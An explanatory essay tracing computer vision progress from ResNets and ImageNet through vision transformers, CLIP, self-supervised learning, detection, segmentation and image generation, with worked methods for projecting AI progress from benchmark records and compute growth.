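# Computer vision since ResNets, and how to project the next decade of AI from its record

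## ResNets, ImageNet and the measures of progress

Computer vision is the field of computing that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph contains, where they are and what is happening. Its most studied task is image classification, in which a program names the object in a photograph from a fixed list. Since 2012 the best programs for this have been neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose settings come from training on labelled examples. A residual network, or ResNet, is a neural network in which each small group of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Four researchers at Microsoft published the design in December 2015. It won that year's main image-classification contest and made networks of more than a hundred layers practical to train. Today's large language models still use this method of adding corrections.

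Vision and language both improved quickly over the next eight years, and forecasters have used those years to project how capable AI will be a decade later. Such a projection is only as reliable as the measurements behind it, and in vision many of those are scores on a single set of photographs called ImageNet.

### How ImageNet is built and scored

ImageNet sorts photographs under the nouns of WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings. The annual contest it describes began in 2010 and uses a subset with 1,000 categories. To find pictures for a category, the organisers entered its names into several image search engines, in English and other languages such as Chinese and Dutch. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for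 small online jobs, then voted on whether each picture showed the object. Some categories needed more votes than others. For example, five people might have to agree that a picture showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer would have to agree that it showed a cat.

The version of ImageNet in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Researchers fit networks to the training images and evaluate them on the validation images. The organisers withhold the test labels and score entries on their own server. A fixed set of questions or images with a scoring rule, like this one, is called a benchmark. None of the 1,000 categories contains another, but many are similar, and 120 are breeds of dog.

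Each image has one label, even if several of the thousand objects appear in it. A photograph of a strawberry beside an apple may have the label "strawberry", and a program cannot know which fruit the labeller chose. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. Top-1 accuracy is the share for which the first guess matches the label, and top-1 error is 100% minus that. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the entries ranked in the same order by top-1 and top-5 error, and from 2012 the contest used only top-5.

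They also checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%, an estimate that later audits revised upwards.

### Training a network, and the result of 2012

A classification network passes the pixel values of an image through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, sums the products, and applies a simple function to the result, most often max(0, x), which turns negative values into zero. In a convolutional layer, the same small grid of weights, perhaps 3 by 3, slides across the whole image, so the layer can detect the same pattern anywhere in it. The last layer produces 1,000 probabilities, one for each label.

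Training starts from random weights. The program runs a batch of labelled images through the network and computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gave the correct labels low probabilities. It then applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, working backwards from the output, to find how the loss would change with each weight. This step, called backpropagation, produces a list of slopes called the gradient. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch. A network that does well on the training images but badly on new ones has overfitted. If a network does badly even on the training images, either the training procedure has failed to find good weights or the network has none to find. ResNets fixed a problem of this second kind.

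Few computer vision researchers used neural networks before 2012. The ImageNet contest's first two winners used hand-designed image features, with top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. Then Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet. It had eight layers of weights, and training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs) made for video games. AlexNet won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry used extra ImageNet pictures, and the team scored 16.4% using only the contest's own training data.

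Most of the ingredients were not new. In one test, a small network using the max(0, x) function reached a 25% training error six times faster than with the older S-shaped function. Random cropping and mirroring multiplied the effective number of training images, and dropout, which switches off half the units in certain layers at random, reduced overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues also in effect made a forecast when they wrote that their experiments suggested they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. They found that removing any one of the convolutional layers made the network worse, which suggested that depth mattered.

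Other teams followed. By 2014 almost every team used convolutional networks, and the winning error rate had fallen to 6.7%. Leading designs soon had sixteen to thirty layers.

### The trouble with depth, and the residual block

Past a certain point, adding layers stopped helping. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained two plain networks on ImageNet, one with 18 layers and one with 34. The deeper network had higher error on new images, but this was not overfitting, because it also had higher error on the training images throughout training.

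This result is strange because the deeper network is, in principle, at least as capable as the shallower one. Inserting 16 layers that pass their input through unchanged into the trained 18-layer network produces a 34-layer network that computes exactly the same outputs. A solution at least as good as the 18-layer one therefore exists, but the training procedure did not reach any such solution.

He and colleagues changed what the layers have to learn. Suppose a group of two or three layers ought to compute some function H(x) of its input x. A plain group has to build H(x) from scratch. Define instead the residual F(x) = H(x) − x, let the layers compute F, and add the input back at the end:

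y = F(x) + x

The "+ x" is a shortcut connection, which carries a copy of the input past the layers and adds it to their output. Both forms can represent the same functions, but they differ in how hard it is to find the right weights. To copy its input, a plain group must learn weight matrices that together amount to a copy, while a residual group only has to shrink its weights to zero. The ideal function is seldom an exact copy, but if it is closer to a copy than to zero, learning the difference should be easier than learning the whole function. He and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and supported it by observing that layers in trained ResNets generally produce smaller outputs than layers in plain networks, as one would expect of small corrections.

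The test was clean, because a shortcut adds no parameters and almost no arithmetic. These are the top-1 errors on the validation images, with predictions averaged over ten crops of each image:

| Depth | Plain network | With shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The shortcuts hardly change the final error of an 18-layer network, though they make training converge faster. They cut the error of a 34-layer network by 3.5 points, so adding depth lowers error again.

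It was less clear why plain networks degrade. The usual explanation was the vanishing gradient, a training signal that shrinks as it passes back through many layers until the early ones stop learning. Kaiming He and colleagues thought this unlikely, since their plain networks used batch normalization (a step that rescales each layer's outputs to a standard spread) and the gradients did not appear to vanish. Training three times as long did not fix the problem. They guessed that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but left the cause open.

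With the obstacle gone, they trained a network with 152 layers, eight times the depth of the VGG networks that had done well in 2014. An ensemble of six ResNets, with averaged predictions, won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. The gain carried over to other tasks. Replacing the VGG network in an object detector with a 101-layer ResNet, with no other changes, raised the detector's score on COCO, a benchmark for locating objects, by a relative 28%.

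People often describe the 3.57% error rate as better than human. The human figure comes from Russakovsky and colleagues, who had two people take the test. One practised on 500 images and then had a top-5 error rate of 5.1% on 1,500. The other practised on 100 and had an error rate of 12.0% on 258. "Human level" here therefore means one diligent person working at about a minute per image. More than a third of that person's errors were confusions between close relatives, such as breeds of dog, and about a quarter came from overlooking that the right category was on the list. The winning program of 2014 had other weaknesses, including small or thin objects, which accounted for about a fifth of its errors and none of the human's. A score below 5.1% shows that a program is better than that person at this test, but it is weak evidence that the program is better at seeing in general.

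### What the shortcut does in a long chain

A follow-up by the same team gave a better account of why shortcuts work. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, wrote out what happens when many residual blocks stand in a row and nothing interferes with the shortcuts. If the first block turns x₀ into x₁ = x₀ + F₁, and the second turns that into x₂ = x₀ + F₁ + F₂, then after n blocks

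xₙ = x₀ + F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ

The output is the original input plus a sum of corrections. In a plain network it is, roughly, the input multiplied by one matrix after another. Now differentiate the loss E to get the training signal that reaches the first block:

dE/dx₀ = dE/dxₙ × (1 + d(F₁ + … + Fₙ)/dx₀)

The 1 carries the signal from the last block straight to the first, however small the weights in between. The signal would vanish only if the second term equaled −1 for every image in a batch, which is improbable.

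The formula also predicts how disturbing the shortcut should harm training. Multiplying each shortcut by 0.5 in a network with 54 blocks turns the 1 into 0.5 to the 54th power, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Kaiming He and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. A 110-layer ResNet had a test error of 6.61%. With halved shortcuts it failed to train properly, and halving the branch as well brought the error only to 12.35%. Putting a learned layer on each shortcut gave 12.22%. Such a layer could have learned to copy its input and so match the original network, but training again failed to find that solution.

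In the 2015 design, a max(0, x) step followed each addition, so the signal did not pass along the path entirely unchanged. The 2016 version moves that step into the branch, where normalization and max(0, x) come before each layer of weights instead of after it. On CIFAR-10, a 1,001-layer network's error fell from 7.61% to 4.92%. On ImageNet, a 200-layer network of the old design had done worse than the 152-layer one, and the new block cut the 200-layer network's error from 21.8% to 20.7%.

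The transformer, the network design that took over language after 2017 and much of vision after 2020, uses the same shortcut. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built it from two kinds of sub-layer: attention, which lets each word's representation draw on those of the others, and a small ordinary network applied to each word separately. They put a residual connection around each sub-layer, so that its output is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where LayerNorm is another rescaling step. As *NormFormer* (2021) points out, this original arrangement normalizes after the addition. Most later large language models normalize inside the branch and leave the shortcut clear, much as the 2016 ResNets do.

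Progress in vision and progress in language do not give a forecaster two independent samples of how a technology develops, because both rely on the same idea about training deep networks.

### Compute and doubling time

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, in a training run. One way to estimate it is to multiply the operations needed per training image by the number of images processed. A 152-layer ResNet needs 11.3 billion multiply-adds to process one image. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" counts each multiply-add as one FLOP, but compute estimates normally count the multiplication and the addition separately, giving 22.6 billion. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so one training image takes about 68 billion. Training ran for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images each, or 154 million images, about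 120 passes through the training set. The product is about 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the speed of the hardware by the time it ran. Vaswani and colleagues give 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for their larger transformer, which they trained on eight GPUs for three and a half days. That works out to 9.5 trillion operations per second per GPU.

Adding compute improves accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Going from a 50-layer ResNet to a 101-layer one doubles the arithmetic per image, from 3.8 to 7.6 billion multiply-adds, and lowers top-1 error from 22.85% to 21.75%. Going to 152 layers adds another 3.7 billion multiply-adds but lowers error only to 21.43%. Better methods can reduce the compute needed to reach a given score, and this reduction over time is called algorithmic progress. Kaiming He and colleagues measured a 16-layer VGG network at 28.07% error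 with 15.3 billion multiply-adds per image. Their 18-layer ResNet reached 27.88% with 1.8 billion, less than an eighth as many. A plain 18-layer network without the ResNet's shortcuts did about as well with the same compute, so the saving must have come from the rest of the design.

Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant percentage rate. If it grows by a factor r over a period t, the doubling time is t × ln 2 / ln r. AlexNet took roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The 152-layer ResNet, 38 months later, took about 22 times as much, which gives a doubling time of eight and a half months. From that ResNet to the large transformer of June 2017, training compute grew only 2.2 times in 18 months, a doubling time of about 16 months. These three models were chosen because they are famous, so the growth rates between them may not reflect a general trend.

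The formula also works for shrinking quantities. The winning top-5 error on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, halving about every 1.9 years. At that rate it would have been 4.7% in 2015, but the actual figure was 3.57%. The same rate would take it below 0.3% in about 2023. The organisers estimated that 0.3% of the labels were wrong, so below that level a program could improve its score only by reproducing the labelling mistakes.

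### Log-odds

Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they stop at 100. A straight line through accuracies will sooner or later predict 104%. The usual remedy is to convert an accuracy p into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of an accuracy p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The 2010 ImageNet winner had a top-5 accuracy of 71.8%, which gives odds of 0.718 / 0.282 = 2.55 and log-odds of 0.93. The 2014 winner, at 93.3%, had odds of 0.933 / 0.067 = 13.9 and log-odds of 2.63. Log-odds therefore rose by 1.70 in four years, or about 0.42 a year.

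The choice of scale changes which years look important. The winning accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 3.1 between 2014 and 2015, the year of ResNets. In log-odds, the gains are 0.12 and 0.66. Log-odds seem to give the better comparison, because the 2011 winner removed about a twelfth of the remaining errors, while the ResNet ensemble removed nearly half. A straight line in log-odds through 2010 and 2014 predicts an error of 4.5% for 2015, which is still too high but a little closer to the actual error than the halving line's prediction. However, log-odds don't account for wrong labels. They treat 100% as the limit, so if the true limit is lower, a straight line will eventually predict accuracies above it.

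Measured error also depends on how the test is run. The 152-layer ResNet has a top-1 error of 23.0% on a single small crop of each image, 21.3% on a single larger crop, and 19.38% when predictions are averaged over several image sizes. The range is 3.6 points for the same network design, slightly more than the improvement from adding shortcuts at 34 layers. A record that takes the first figure from one paper and the last from another will count this difference in testing as progress.

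### The projection and its check

The task is to project ten years ahead from the results between December 2015 and the end of 2023, the eight-year record. The projection therefore covers a longer period than the data. Results from 2024 to 2026, the test years, are left out of the fitting and used to check it. Fitting a method to early data and scoring it on later data is called a backtest. The ImageNet example above was a small backtest, with four years of trend and one year of test.

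A forecaster working in late 2026 already knows what happened after 2023 and can easily pick a curve that fits those results without meaning to. The forecaster can guard against this by choosing the measure and the method from the eight-year record alone, writing down the prediction with a range, and only then looking at the test years. Even a method that passes has been tested on only three years, while the forecast covers ten, and errors in a growth rate compound. If compute really doubles every twelve months and the forecaster has assumed ten months, the forecast is too high by a factor of about 1.5 after three years, which might be mistaken for noise, and by a factor of 4 after ten years.

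## The record in computer vision from 2015 to 2026

Histories of ImageNet scores differ. Some mix single networks with ensembles, and most mix networks trained only on ImageNet images with networks first trained on billions of others. With outside images allowed, top-1 accuracy rises from 78.6% in December 2015 to 91.0% in May 2022, but it stays below 88% without them.

### Which results to include

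The table in the next part lists top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, with one network per entry and any training data allowed. It uses top-1 because top-5 accuracy had already reached 98.0% by June 2019, which left little room to tell later networks apart. It leaves out ensembles because they gain accuracy by using extra computing. The best single ResNet that He and colleagues tested had a top-5 error of 4.49%, almost a percentage point higher than their winning ensemble's. "Model soups", a method from 2022, averages the weights of many fine-tuned copies of a network. It seems right to count these soups because the result runs as one network, even though each took many training runs to make.

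It is harder to decide whether to include results that rely on outside data. They belong in a record of what vision systems can do, because developers will go on using such data, but not in a record of how much methods improved on a fixed set of pictures. It is easy to keep both records. In the ImageNet-only series, nearly all the progress came by the end of 2021. *VOLO* (2021) reports 87.1% in June, and the masked autoencoder reached 87.8% that November. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% as the best result for its size and compute.

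Training recipes matter too. Codesota's *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, an online leaderboard, lists the original 50-layer ResNet at 76.15% and the same network with a newer recipe at 80.4%. *MAPS* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison of designs because it lists networks trained only on ImageNet and taken from a single software library. AlexNet scores 56.5%, ResNet-50 scores 76.1%, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a 2022 convolutional network with slightly more parameters than ResNet-50, scores 82.5%.

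Dates need checking against the original papers. The Codesota leaderboard dates CoCa, which set the record in May 2022, to December 2025. A plot using that date would place the record three and a half years too late and show rapid progress when there was none.

### The ImageNet record

Many of the scores below come from a list in *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). *CoAtNet* (2021) gives more exact figures for the vision transformers, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* gives the date of the first result above 90%. A core-day is one core of a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks, running for a day. JFT is Google's private collection of labelled photographs.

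| Date | Network | Top-1 | Pictures beyond ImageNet | Training compute, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 | ResNet-152 | 78.6% | none | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Dec 2017 | PNASNet-5 | 82.9% | none | |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101, weakly supervised | 85.4% | 940 million from Instagram, with hashtags | |
| Jun 2019 | The same, with resolution corrected | 86.4% | the same | |
| Nov 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 300 million from JFT, labels unused | 12,300 TPUv3 core-days |
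| Oct 2020 | ViT-H/14 | 88.55% | 300 million from JFT | 2,500 TPUv3 core-days |
| Jan 2021 | Meta Pseudo Labels | 90.2% | 300 million from JFT, labels unused | 22,500 TPUv3 core-days |
| Jun 2021 | ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 3 billion from JFT | over 30,000 TPUv3 core-days |
| Jun 2021 | CoAtNet-7 | 90.88% | 3 billion from JFT | about 20,000 TPUv3 core-days |
| May 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | 3 billion from JFT, 1.8 billion with web captions | 10,240 TPUv4 chip-days |
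| Feb 2023 | BASIC-L, trained with Lion | 91.1% | billions, labelled and captioned | |

The ResNet-152 figure uses ten crops of each image; testing at several image sizes would raise it by two points.

CoCa's image encoder has about a billion parameters and divides each image into 256 patches. Each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per patch, so a forward pass takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per image, and the backward pass brings the total to three times that. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 65,536 images, so the image encoder alone took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, some 5,000 times the compute of the 152-layer ResNet. Between the two models, the error rate fell from 21.4% to 9.0%.

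Most of that fall came early. Error dropped to 9.8% by January 2021 and then only to 8.9% over the next two years. The last improvements are also hard to distinguish from chance. For an accuracy near 91% on 50,000 images, the standard error from the choice of images is about 0.13 points, and CoCa beat CoAtNet-7 by 0.12 points. Two networks tested on the same images share much of this noise, so a paired comparison could still find a real difference, but such a small gap is weak evidence for a forecast.

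Two later results passed CoCa. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) used an evolutionary search over short programs to find a new rule for updating weights, called Lion. Training with Lion instead of the older rule raised the score of a network called BASIC-L from 90.9% to 91.1%. In November 2023, Srivastava and Sharma's *OmniVec* reported 92.4% for a network that also trains on video, audio, text and 3D data.

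The OmniVec figure would be the record, but it is better listed separately because it removes about 15% of the remaining errors in one step, more than all the work of the previous two years, and the paper mentions no large outside collection of photographs. The paper's text and tables also disagree elsewhere. Accuracy on Places-365, a scene-recognition benchmark, is 63.5% in a table and 61.6% in the text. Codesota lists neither OmniVec nor the Lion result and marks the benchmark as saturated. Wrong labels partly explain why the record stopped moving, since one CLIP network in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) scores 77.0% on the original validation set and 87.1% on a cleaner one.

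### Hashtags, teachers and patches

The jump to 85.4% in 2018 came from using Instagram hashtags as inexpensive labels. Researchers at Facebook trained a network to predict the hashtags on photographs, then replaced its last layer and trained it further on ImageNet. Training an existing network further on a new task is called fine-tuning. Learning from hashtags is a form of weak supervision because they are often wrong or irrelevant, but the network still learned more from 940 million of them than from a million clean labels.

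A year later, the same network gained another point of accuracy without any new photographs. Standard training enlarges random crops, so objects tend to appear bigger in training than in testing. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) corrects for this by testing at a higher resolution and retraining only the last normalization and classification layers to match. The usual test had understated the 2018 network's ability.

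Noisy Student used no existing labels beyond ImageNet's. A "teacher" network trained on ImageNet predicts labels for 300 million other images. A larger "student" network then trains on the real and predicted labels together, while random distortions of the images and randomly disabled parts of the network make the task harder. The student becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats. Some of the predicted labels are wrong, but the student has to give consistent answers under distortions the teacher didn't face when labeling, and it ends up more accurate than the teacher.

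The vision transformer, or ViT, was published in October 2020 and dropped convolution almost entirely. The basic version cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Each square holds 768 numbers, three colour values per pixel. A learned matrix turns these numbers into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the square's position. A transformer then processes the resulting vectors the same way it processes words. Attention compares every square with every other, which makes about 38,000 pairs. Doubling the width and height of the image gives four times as many squares and sixteen times as many pairs.

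Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Vision transformers have to learn most of this from data. When trained on ImageNet alone, the first vision transformers were less accurate than comparable ResNets, and they pulled ahead only when trained on hundreds of millions of images. ViT-H/14, a vision transformer, slightly beat Noisy Student, a convolutional network, with about a fifth of the core-days of training.

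The switch to transformers made little difference to ImageNet accuracy once the training recipes had caught up, though it mattered a great deal for combining images with text. CoAtNet put convolution back into the early layers, and one version reached 88.56% using only public ImageNet pictures, including the larger collection of 21,000 categories. That matches ViT-H/14, a model 2.3 times larger that trained on 23 times as many pictures. In its ImageNet-only comparison, *ViT-5* reports 85.5% for the best previous convolutional network and 85.4% for the best previous transformer.

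### Matching images to captions

All these networks still needed ImageNet's list of 1,000 categories. CLIP, which OpenAI released in early 2021, learned from 400 million images and the captions that came with them on the web. It has two encoders, one turning an image into a vector x and the other turning a caption into a vector y. Training takes a batch of N pairs and scores every image against every caption. For image i, the loss is

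−ln [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/σ) ]

where the sum runs over all N captions and σ is a learned number that controls how sharply the scores separate. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. A mirrored term asks each caption to find its image. Large batches make the task harder, because the right caption has to beat thousands of wrong ones.

A trained model of this kind can classify pictures without training on any ImageNet examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short caption for each category, such as "a photo of a strawberry", and the model picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet this way, about the same as a ResNet-50 trained on all 1.28 million labelled pictures.

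CoCa trained a model to write captions word by word as well as match them to images. In a small-scale test by Yu and colleagues, adding the writing task raised zero-shot accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6% and the score on a benchmark of questions about images from 59.2% to 69.0%, using 18% more compute. CoCa also treated JFT's labels as captions, so one training run could use both labelled and captioned images. Before training, the team removed 3.6 million pictures that closely resembled ones in the test sets.

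Zero-shot scores kept climbing after the fine-tuned record had flattened. They went from CLIP's 76.2% to CoCa's 86.3% in May 2022, and then to 88.3% for BASIC-L with Lion in February 2023. The fine-tuned record rose by less than a point over those two years. Lion added 2.6 points to BASIC-L's zero-shot accuracy but only 0.2 to its fine-tuned accuracy. A forecaster who tracked only the fine-tuned record would have missed how rapidly networks were learning to do without the labelled examples.

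Some of the apparent gains again reflected ability that older models already had. Researchers had generally thought CLIP a poor starting point for fine-tuning. In *CLIP Itself is a Strong Fine-tuner*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one of the original CLIP networks with better training settings and got 88.0%, close to the results of much more elaborate methods.

### Learning without labels or captions

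Self-supervised learning trains on images without labels. In DINO, a method Facebook researchers published in April 2021, a student network and a teacher network process different crops of the same photograph, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's past weights, so the training targets don't come from an outside source. Without a safeguard, both networks could end up giving the same output for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting from the teacher's outputs their running average and concentrating each output on its largest values.

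Such a network has no categories, so testing it takes an extra step. *Growing to See* (2026) describes the usual methods. In linear probing, researchers freeze the network and train a single layer on top to sort its outputs into the 1,000 classes. In nearest-neighbour classification, they give each validation image the most common label among the training images with the most similar outputs. *Growing to See* trains seven probes with different learning rates and reports the best validation score. This uses the same images to select the probe and to evaluate it, which can inflate the score slightly.

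DINO reached 80.1% on ImageNet by linear probing in 2021. DINOv2, from April 2023, trained on 142 million selected images and reached 86.5%. DINOv3, from August 2025, has 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 billion images and reached 88.4%. This ImageNet series, at least, kept rising through the test years, though by smaller steps.

The best linear-probe score of any kind seems to be the 89.3% in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026). CoCa scored 90.6% in 2022 with its encoder frozen, but it used a small attention layer on top instead of a linear one. Putting both scores in one series would make vision models appear to have got worse between 2022 and 2026.

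### Finding and outlining objects

Object detection, unlike classification, requires a network to locate objects. In COCO, the standard benchmark, a detector must draw a box around each object from 80 categories. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds a threshold. Average precision summarises the fraction of predicted boxes that are correct as the detector goes from reporting only its most confident predictions to reporting nearly all of them. COCO's main score averages this over the categories and over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so loosely placed boxes lower the score.

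On the COCO object-detection benchmark, He and colleagues scored 27.2 with a standard detector built on a 101-layer ResNet. The same detector scored 48.4 at the loosest threshold for overlap between predicted and true boxes, so many of its boxes were on the right object but badly fitted. Their winning contest entry, an ensemble with several refinements, reached 37.4. A transformer called Swin scored 58.7 in March 2021, and Co-DETR scored 66.0 in work first released in late 2022. DINOv3 scored 66.1 in 2025, on a different split of the images and with a frozen backbone. Progress on COCO therefore slowed at about the same time as progress on ImageNet, though COCO is a different task with its own images and labels. Either both benchmarks had little room left for improvement or researchers had moved to other work, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which.

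Segmentation marks the exact pixels of each object. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) came out in April 2023. A user clicks on a point or draws a box, and the model outlines the object there, even if it fits no training category. To build the training data, Meta had early versions propose outlines, had people correct them, and retrained the model until it could produce outlines by itself. The final dataset held 1.1 billion outlines on 11 million images. SAM 2, released in 2024, could also follow objects through video. SAM 3, released in November 2025, outlines every object that matches a short phrase. It roughly doubled earlier systems' scores on Meta's own benchmark.

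Each version of SAM addressed a new task, so there is no single performance curve to extrapolate. Much of the progress in vision after 2022 was also on new tasks, and a record made only of long-running benchmarks will miss it.

The record can also be wrong in the opposite direction, by lagging behind the models, as it was for video questions. Video-MMMU tests what a model can learn from educational videos, and its human baseline is 74.4%. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) gives 66.0% as the best score on the benchmark's leaderboard and concludes that no model had matched people by 2025. But Google had reported 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a score the leaderboard did not include.

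### Making images and video

Image generation has a standard score as well, the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It passes real and generated pictures through a classification network, then compares the averages (μ) and the spreads (Σ) of the network's internal outputs:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

FID measures how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones, and lower scores are better. For 256 × 256 pictures of ImageNet categories, BigGAN-deep scored about 7.0 in 2018. OpenAI's guided diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, scored 4.6 in 2021. A diffusion model built on a transformer scored 2.3 in December 2022, and a method called REPA had reached 1.4 by October 2024. ImageNet's real validation photographs score about 1.8. The REPA pictures scored better than real photographs without being more realistic, so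 FID was no longer measuring realism by then.

Progress outside ImageNet is visible but harder to score. OpenAI's DALL·E made small, often muddled pictures from written descriptions in January 2021, and DALL·E 2 made convincing ones in April 2022. OpenAI's Sora produced videos of up to a minute in February 2024, and Google's Veo 3 added sound in May 2025. Researchers then generated more than 18,000 videos with Veo 3 to test its other abilities. According to Stanford HAI, it could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes, though it hadn't been trained for either task.

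### Ngo's argument from examples

In *Visualizing the deep learning revolution* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses similar examples from vision, games, language and science to argue three points. AI had advanced so far that it was getting hard to name tasks it couldn't do. The gains came mainly from scaling up simple algorithms, with little help from deeper theory. Most experts had not predicted this progress, and many of those who did also warn of existential risk from artificial general intelligence.

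Examples are good evidence for part of this. One photorealistic picture made from a written description proves that a program can make one, and does so more vividly than any benchmark score. A gallery also shows abilities that nobody had thought to test, which matters when each new model changes the task.

The pace of progress is harder to judge from pictures. People can rank pictures by quality, but they cannot say whether the step from blurry to sharp is bigger than the step from sharp to lifelike. Galleries also tend to show the best of many attempts, in the fields where things went well, so an ability that works one time in fifty can look the same as one that works every time. Once the pictures pass for photographs, later progress hardly shows.

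Stanford HAI's report has a better-controlled gallery, which shows images from eight versions of the image generator Midjourney, all given the same prompt for a hyper-realistic Harry Potter. Five of the versions came out in the 13 months to March 2023, and three in the next 25 months. That might mean progress slowed, or only that the company released new versions less often. To measure the pace of progress, someone would have to choose the prompts in advance, keep each version's first image for each prompt, and ask people to compare the images without knowing which version made them.

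Ngo's point about scale is consistent with the 5,000-fold growth in compute between ResNet-152 and CoCa. But new methods arrived over the same years, and a picture from 2023 reflects both those methods and the added compute. Judging the claim about experts requires a full list of forecasts, including the confident ones that failed.

### Where progress was slow

Resistance to adversarial images improved more slowly than the results in the gallery. An adversarial image is one altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. The usual test uses CIFAR-10 and lets an attacker shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The main defence is to generate such images during training and teach the network to classify them correctly.

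A leading method from 2017 classifies about 44% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a strong standard set of attacks. The best result was about 66% in 2020 and 71% in 2023. Accuracy on unaltered images was above 99% by 2023.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training by varying the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic training images. They found that earlier teams had used compute inefficiently, and by balancing these factors better they set a new record of 74% accuracy on attacked images. Another method reached about 75% later that year. But the fitted curves level off near 90%, and getting far beyond the record by scale alone would take an impractical amount of compute. The team also showed people the attacked images and estimated that human accuracy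 would level off near 90% too, because some attacks change a tiny picture so much that the original label no longer fits. The ceiling is therefore partly a result of the test itself, though the networks' progress towards it has still been slow.

Networks did much better on unusual but unaltered photographs. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. CLIP scored 77.2% on it zero-shot, and CoCa scored 90.2% a little over a year later. Robustness was therefore one of the fastest or one of the slowest areas to improve in the record, depending on the test.

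Models that take in both images and text are still unreliable on simple visual questions. According to Stanford HAI, the best model in early 2026 read analog clocks correctly about half the time, compared with 90% for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when the score required consistent success across repeated tries and variants. Much of that drop comes from compounding, because four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being right are all right only 89% of the time.

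Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less there than on text and symbols. The 73% is a share of errors, so it depends on how many of the prompts involve pictures and on how the questions were selected. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam is designed to find weaknesses and is a poor guide to how often models fail in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) used 2,876 short questions that people can reliably answer from the image alone, and it also found consistent weaknesses.

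## The record in language, and how to compare its pace with vision

In 2015 the best networks for text could translate a sentence passably and do little else. By November 2026 a mathematician working with a language model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The language record for those years is a series of tests rather than a single benchmark like ImageNet for vision. Researchers wrote several of these tests because models had neared the maximum score on the previous one.

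### From recurrent networks to the transformer

The standard design in 2015 was the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, based on the list's previous values and the new word. Researchers scored its translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the short word sequences in a translation match those in human ones. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported a record of 25.9 from English to German with an ensemble of networks that used attention. Attention let the networks look back at the source sentence while writing the translation. One form of attention added 5.0 points.

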